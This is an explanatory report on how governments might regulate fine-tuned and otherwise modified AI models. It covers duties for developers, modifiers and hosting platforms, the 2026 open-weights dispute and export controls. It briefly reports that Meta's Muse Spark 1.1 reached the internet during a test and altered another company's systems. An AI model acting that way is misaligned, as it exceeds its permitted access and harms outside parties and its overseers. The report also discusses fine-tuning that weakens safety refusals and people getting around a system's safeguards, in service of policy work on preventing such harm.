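| Dangerous subjects in the training data | Targets some of the riskiest fine-tuning | Hard to separate weapons-related biology from ordinary biology |
| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Ignores how large the change was |
| Gain in ability | Good guide to some risks | Requires tests, and only works after the change |
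| Control over the weights | Selects modifiers who can fix problems | Could treat open models unfairly; misses hosted fine-tuning |

The pharmacy firm is small and its fine-tuning was cheap, so the criteria that are easiest to measure would miss it. A criterion based on safety features would fit the firm much better, but someone would have to test the assistant to find out that its refusals had changed.

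### Requiring upstream developers to limit the risk

Upstream developers are far fewer than downstream modifiers, which leaves fewer companies to supervise, and they usually have more money and expertise. Governments could require them to test likely modifications, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning on their own services and tell modifiers which changes are dangerous. Governments could also require a safety margin, so that a model still meets its safety requirements after an ordinary amount of modification. Many developers already do some of this voluntarily.

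Another possible duty is to block fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of compute, such as 10% of the original training compute, unless the developer makes extra checks. In the pharmacy case, that limit would be 15,000 times the compute the software firm used. The limit might stop someone from making the model much more capable, but it would not prevent fine-tuning from accidentally damaging the model's refusals.

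Most of these duties also assume that the developer controls the weights, so they wouldn't work once the weights are published. If the rules applied only upstream, a regulator might also have no power over someone who modified a model and made it dangerous. Williams and colleagues describe how a developer could get around such rules by setting up a separate company to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the developer to do. Governments could prevent this by holding whoever has economic control responsible.

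Strict upstream duties could also discourage useful modification. A developer held responsible for every change may forbid all changes, which would protect it from both fines and competition. If it has to monitor customers closely, it may store their private conversations for long periods.

An invented example shows how the costs might compare. Suppose 1,000 firms sell products built on one open-weight model, and ordinary fine-tuning would make 200 of those products unsafe. The developer could spend €500,000 before release to make refusals more durable, which would prevent half of these failures. Each firm could also spend €3,000 comparing its version with the base model, which would catch 80% of the remaining failures.

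| Measure | Total cost | Unsafe products prevented | Cost per unsafe product prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes refusals more durable | €500,000 | 100 | €5,000 |
| Every firm tests, and the developer does nothing | €3 million | 160 | €18,750 |
| Every firm tests after the developer's work | €3 million | 80 | €37,500 |
| Only 200 health firms test after the developer's work | €600,000 | 48 | €12,500 |

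The figures for health firms assume that they make 60 of the 100 products left unsafe after the developer's work. On these numbers, the developer should act first because its work is the cheapest per failure. But that work would still leave 100 unsafe products on sale, and testing would be worth paying for wherever one failure could injure somebody. Testing only the health products costs a third as much per failure as testing everything. This order could change if durable refusals proved much more expensive or wore off quickly, as many existing defences do.

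### Relying on guidance and liability law

Governments could instead publish voluntary guidance and let the courts deal with any harm. Guidance needs no new legislation, and a government can use it to try out a duty before making it compulsory. Judges may also consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Liability law can cover harms that regulators did not foresee, and firms whose products hurt nobody pay only for insurance and precautions.

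Williams and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Thousands of small modifiers may never read the guidance. An injured person often can't get the evidence to show which company was careless, and case law develops more slowly than AI. Courts also act only after the injury, when the company responsible may have no money left.

### The order that Williams and colleagues recommend

Williams and colleagues would start with guidance for upstream developers and downstream modifiers. It would advise modifiers to choose base models that come with proper documentation and a way to report incidents, and to investigate any change that may have raised the risk. It would advise developers to name the modifications they prohibit, recommend tests, number their versions clearly, and warn modifiers about dangerous changes where they can.

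When governments regulate upstream developers, Williams and colleagues want the law to make them consider modifications in their risk assessments. A developer would have to work out which changes could make its model unacceptably dangerous and add safeguards where feasible. Governments would meanwhile investigate harms to find out whether modified models had caused them. If enough harm continued, they would regulate a small group of modifiers, selected with three questions:

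1. Do the rules for upstream developers already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no new duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If it didn't, does it have another reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk? Such reasons include a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute.

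A modifier in this group would have to register, describe the change and its intended use, and show that the risk was acceptable. It could do so by adding safeguards or by using the model only in a restricted setting. Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption if the developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. A worst-case test like OpenAI's could provide that evidence.

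These duties probably wouldn't apply to the pharmacy firm. Its base model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a regime limited to the most powerful models wouldn't cover it. A broader regime probably wouldn't either, because the firm weakened the refusals by accident. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a compute limit could start at 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under the rules. With the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, that limit would be about 24,000 times the compute the firm used. The duties might still apply if the developer had specifically warned about fine-tuning on medical material.

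The word "knowingly" discourages firms from comparing versions, because a firm that finds weaker refusals may have to register, while one that never looks can say it didn't know. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring anyone who sells a modified model for a sensitive use, such as medical advice, to run a basic comparison.

Waiting for evidence of harm is also risky. It is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury, and if modifiers keep poor records, governments could watch for years and learn very little. Duties to keep records and report serious incidents would therefore make more sense at the start of the sequence than at the end.

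### What medicines, aircraft and chemicals have in common with models

Other industries already regulate companies that change or pass on somebody else's product. Williams and colleagues look at several of them for ideas.

AI rules could let people who modify a model make small changes freely if it still passed the original's safety tests. Medicines are regulated in a similar way. A company that copies a branded medicine has to show that its version is equivalent, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. After approval, EU and UK rules let a manufacturer make minor changes by notifying the regulator, but require permission for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. Equivalence is much harder to show for a language model, though, because nobody can list everything it might do.

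Aircraft modification is a closer match to fine-tuning. An outside company that wants to fit new wingtips to save fuel needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. An extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate. A fine-tuned model also needs testing as a whole, but people who modify AI models don't yet have tests as dependable as the agreed airworthiness tests that aircraft engineers use.

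In the EU, sellers of chemicals that can be used to make bombs must check that each buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious orders. Vetting customers for hosted fine-tuning is similar. Such checks work poorly for published weights because, unlike chemicals, weights can be copied, so one approved recipient can supply everyone else.

A less burdensome proposal borrows from food law. A food company in the EU must know who supplied each product and which business received it, so that regulators can trace contamination in both directions. A similar rule could require modifiers to record their base model and their commercial customers. These records wouldn't reveal every private download, but they would let a developer's warning reach the pharmacy chain through the software firm.

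### Measures for each part of the open-model chain

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, held a workshop on open models with the code-sharing platform GitHub in April 2024. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang turned the discussion into 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm, and named which parties should lead each measure and which should support it.

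Developers lead or share the lead on 12 of the 15. These include filtering training data, testing for misuse, giving guidance to modifiers and releasing models in stages. Companies that build applications share the lead on six, including monitoring how people use them. Hosting services lead or share the lead on five. Modifiers share the lead on only one, adding safeguards suited to a particular use, though they support seven others.

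This division assigned little to the companies that make the changes. Srikumar and colleagues expected that these companies might need closer attention as their part of the industry matured, and the later research on accidental damage strengthens that argument. The pharmacy firm is best placed to test its own version, so it should lead that work instead of supporting the developer's tests.

In the report's example of sexual images made without a person's consent, no one party can do everything, but each can catch some of what the others miss. Developers can keep harmful pictures out of the training data, and modifiers can add filters. A hosting service can remove models built to make such images, an application can let victims report the images, and a social network can stop them from spreading.

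All 15 measures are recommendations, and some could have side effects. For example, a licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce and may send users to a less restricted model whose developer has spent less on safety. The scheme also does not specify who pays when several parties have each done part of their job.

### Duties for hosting platforms

A hosting platform can act on behalf of thousands of modifiers at once, and a regulator can usually find it. The platform can watch for misuse and suspend customers if it runs the model itself, but not if it only stores the files for download.

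Srikumar and colleagues suggest that platforms could review a model's documentation, licence and safety tests, after a complaint or before publication. Platforms could remove a dangerous model, ask its uploader to change it, or make it harder to find. Reviews before publication would be difficult for developers who post unfinished work many times a day. Such reviews could also make the platform look more like a publisher than a neutral host, with more responsibility for everything it carries.

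A lighter duty would be to require uploaders to name the base model and say what they changed. Platforms already have fields for this, and making them compulsory would take little extra work. The platform could also pass on security warnings about a base model to everyone who had named it. It couldn't guarantee that a model was safe just because its form was complete.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon to stop offering any model that fails a compulsory government safety review. This would keep the model away from most ordinary businesses and many careless users. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, who could get a copy abroad or from someone who had already downloaded it.

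### Giving responsibility to whoever has control

In the 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who created the free website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for what it controls: developers for testing and release, distributors for a model's recorded origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for what their systems can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident if each could have prevented it.

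Buytaert compares this with the rules on drunk driving. Governments set safety standards for cars, license drivers and bars, and limit how much drivers may drink. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable if that customer later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls one of the decisions that can lead to an accident.

In the pharmacy example, the principle makes the firm responsible for its training data and tests, and the chain responsible for its new system prompt. Under the same principle, the developer should still answer for its decision to release a flawed base model, even though it later lost control of the copies. Otherwise, a developer could escape its duties by giving up control on purpose.

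Control is still an incomplete guide to responsibility, because a party can control a change without understanding it. The pharmacist who types in a correction influences the next version of the assistant but can't foresee what the training will do. The party with control may also lack the money to compensate a victim. A rule based on control would need to specify how much a party must know before its control makes it responsible, and who pays if that party can't.

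### Accountability as a network of checks

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, think accountability should cover the whole supply chain, include continuous monitoring after release, and extend to users. The system they proposed with two colleagues in 2021 centred on the team that builds an AI application. Under the new proposal, auditors, insurers, investors, campaign groups and governments would all put pressure on the companies in the chain.

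Their example is an imaginary government agency that buys a system to find security threats in public messages. A model developer, a platform and an integration company each supply part of it. Over time, staff start using it to monitor the whole population and infer people's political views, and they get around its safeguards. An audit of one company would reveal only part of this. In the proposed network, the platform might notice the unusual pattern of use, the developer might already have documented the risk of political inferences, and the integration company might see that the agency had changed the system's purpose.

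Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe accountability as "composable", meaning that each company can vouch for its own part and later companies can rely on those assurances. Fine-tuning is a problem for this idea because a certificate for the base model would be poor evidence about the fine-tuned pharmacy assistant. The firm would have to renew the assurance after each change instead of passing it on.

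The proposal's best feature is that it brings in companies with a financial reason to check. An insurer could refuse to cover the pharmacy firm until it tests every version, which would help both to prevent harm and to pay for it. But this depends on reliable tests and shared information. Percy and d'Avila Garcez warn that without them, voluntary checks could become fragmented, performative or controlled by dominant companies. They also accept that some risks, such as those to national security or basic rights, may need formal regulation.

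### When learning separates control from expertise

All these proposals are harder to apply if a model keeps changing in use. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that AI developers are good targets for regulation today because they usually have the expertise to find risks and the control to reduce them. If everyday use could permanently change a capable model, control would shift to users who know much less about it, and there might eventually be as many versions of the model as users.

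Models that learn from use after release would weaken several kinds of rule. The compute used in the original training would be a worse guide to what a model can do, and an audit before release would describe only its starting point. Rules about how an AI company runs itself would not cover changes that happen once the model has left the company. Wilf-Townsend treats this as a future problem, because no laboratory had yet released a general model that learns from everyday use as people do.

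Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that successfully trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company then adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's use of the tool over time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The rival rules would treat this case quite differently.

| Rule | Who would have the main duty | Difficulty |
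|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers | The software company, and perhaps the agent | The agent changed the model without meaning to |
| Regulate upstream developers | The developer | It can't foresee every way an industry's customers will use the tool |
| Guidance and liability law | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Clients may never learn why they got a worse offer |
| Partnership on AI's measures | The software company, for safeguards suited to insurance | Nothing compels it to act |
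| Responsibility follows control | The company for how the tool can learn; the agent for deliberate misuse | The agent has control without understanding |
| Accountability ecosystem | All three, with outside monitoring | Somebody has to combine the evidence |

The agent would struggle to notice the problem. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 20% of applicants in one racial group and 26% in another, and the agent sees 100 otherwise similar applicants from each. The standard error of the difference is

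$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}+\frac{0.26\times0.74}{100}} \approx 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points. The 6-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The software company could instead send the agent's version 5,000 invented applications for each group. The standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, and the gap would be obvious.

The software company should therefore have the main duty to prevent this harm if it hosts the agent's version. It can foresee discrimination in insurance, run one test for all its customers and reset a version that fails. The developer should warn the company that learning could weaken the original protections. Making the agent responsible for accidental changes would add little safety and could discourage agents from using the tool. The agent should still be responsible for ignoring a clear warning or deliberately teaching the tool to discriminate.

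If the tool runs on the agent's own computer, the software company may be unable to see or reset it. The company could instead limit in advance what the tool can learn, or make it return to an approved version at regular intervals. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for such limits and for continuous monitoring of individual versions. Monitoring could expose clients' private information, so a company should monitor the tool with invented applications rather than real files where they work equally well.

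### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the question of who controls modified models became part of a larger political argument. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American research.

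Companies responded with a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, with OpenAI among the later ones. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and public bodies use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that outside researchers can examine open models, and that defenders need capable models to protect their systems from attackers who already have them. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they want protections that target demonstrated harms, and they oppose premature restrictions.

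Anthropic did not sign. In a statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models using their answers, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models only, whether open or closed.

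Amodei also disputes the claim that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, somebody might use a model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. This is a strong objection to a general claim about defence, though the signatories wrote only that safety as a whole "may depend" on giving more people access. The balance probably differs between fields, and the argument that access helps defenders is stronger in software, where companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

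Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Companies that sell closed models benefit from restrictions on open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules mainly protect the largest companies. Exempting less capable models reduces that risk for start-ups, but doesn't remove it for a small company that wants to publish a powerful model.

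MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a mistake but thinks the campaign for open models went too far. The administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from review.

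Developers can test an open model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models. That is true in some cases, but it is a weaker answer because the provider of a closed model can still cut off the customer.

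Buytaert would block a release only if clear evidence showed that it would make mass casualties or similar harm much easier to cause, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that point. This is a reasonable standard for such a drastic step, but a government that doesn't test open models would struggle to find the evidence. Someone who strongly prefers openness could therefore still support compulsory tests for the most capable models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also look for a path between fully open and fully closed models.

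Neither the letter nor Anthropic's statement would help the pharmacy customer much. The dispute over release is mostly about extremely capable models and deliberate attacks, while the software firm made an accidental change to a model that might be exempt from testing. Even if that dispute were settled, governments would still have to decide what ordinary modifiers should do.

### What export controls can do after publication

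On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 with a licence that lets companies anywhere download and run it.

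The government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because Anthropic still controlled them, but giving the same order to the developer of a published model wouldn't withdraw the copies other people hold. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where many people depend on something a government can restrict. Computing power is one example. The law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department added controls in November on advanced chips and on some remote use of foreign data centres.

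Such controls may slow a laboratory that needs thousands of chips to train or greatly improve a model, but they can't do much about ordinary fine-tuning. A modern chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 29 hours for the pharmacy firm's first job, although the firm would have to spread the work over several chips because the model is too large for one chip's memory.

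Controls on open models themselves would have other drawbacks. Just Security warns that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. A licensing system could also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system anyway.

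### Duties by party and stage

The table separates binding law, practices some companies already follow, and proposals. Some of the laws apply only in certain places or to certain models, and several EU duties have not yet taken effect.

| Party | Stage | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Before release | Document the model for authorities and companies that build on it | Law: EU AI Act, with an exemption for some open-source models |
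| Upstream developer | Before and after release | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Law: EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
| Upstream developer | When releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Law: California's SB 53 |
| Upstream developer | Before release | Test what modifiers could turn the model into | Practice: OpenAI's gpt-oss. Proposed more widely: Williams and colleagues |
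| Upstream developer | After release | Warn modifiers about risky changes and recommend tests | Proposed: Williams and colleagues |
| Hosting platform | When someone uploads a model | Review its documentation and safety tests | Proposed: Srikumar and colleagues |
| Hosting platform | During hosted fine-tuning | Screen training data or test the result | Practice: OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Modifier | When supplying a changed model | Document the change and summarise the training data | Law: EU AI Act, above the compute threshold. Practice: uneven below it |
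| Modifier | Before supplying a risky change | Register and show that the risk is acceptable | Proposed for selected modifiers: Williams and colleagues |
| Modifier | After substantially modifying a high-risk system | Get the system assessed again | Law: EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer | On giving a system a high-risk purpose | Take on the provider's duties | Law: EU AI Act, from the same dates |
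| Deployer | During use | Monitor results and report incidents | Practice: some companies. Proposed more widely: Percy and d'Avila Garcez |
| Manufacturer, including some modifiers | After an injury | Compensate people hurt by a defective product | Law: EU Product Liability Directive, for products first sold after 8 December 2026, through national laws |
| User | During use | Avoid deliberate misuse | Law: where the conduct is illegal. Practice: terms of service. Proposed: stronger checks on users |
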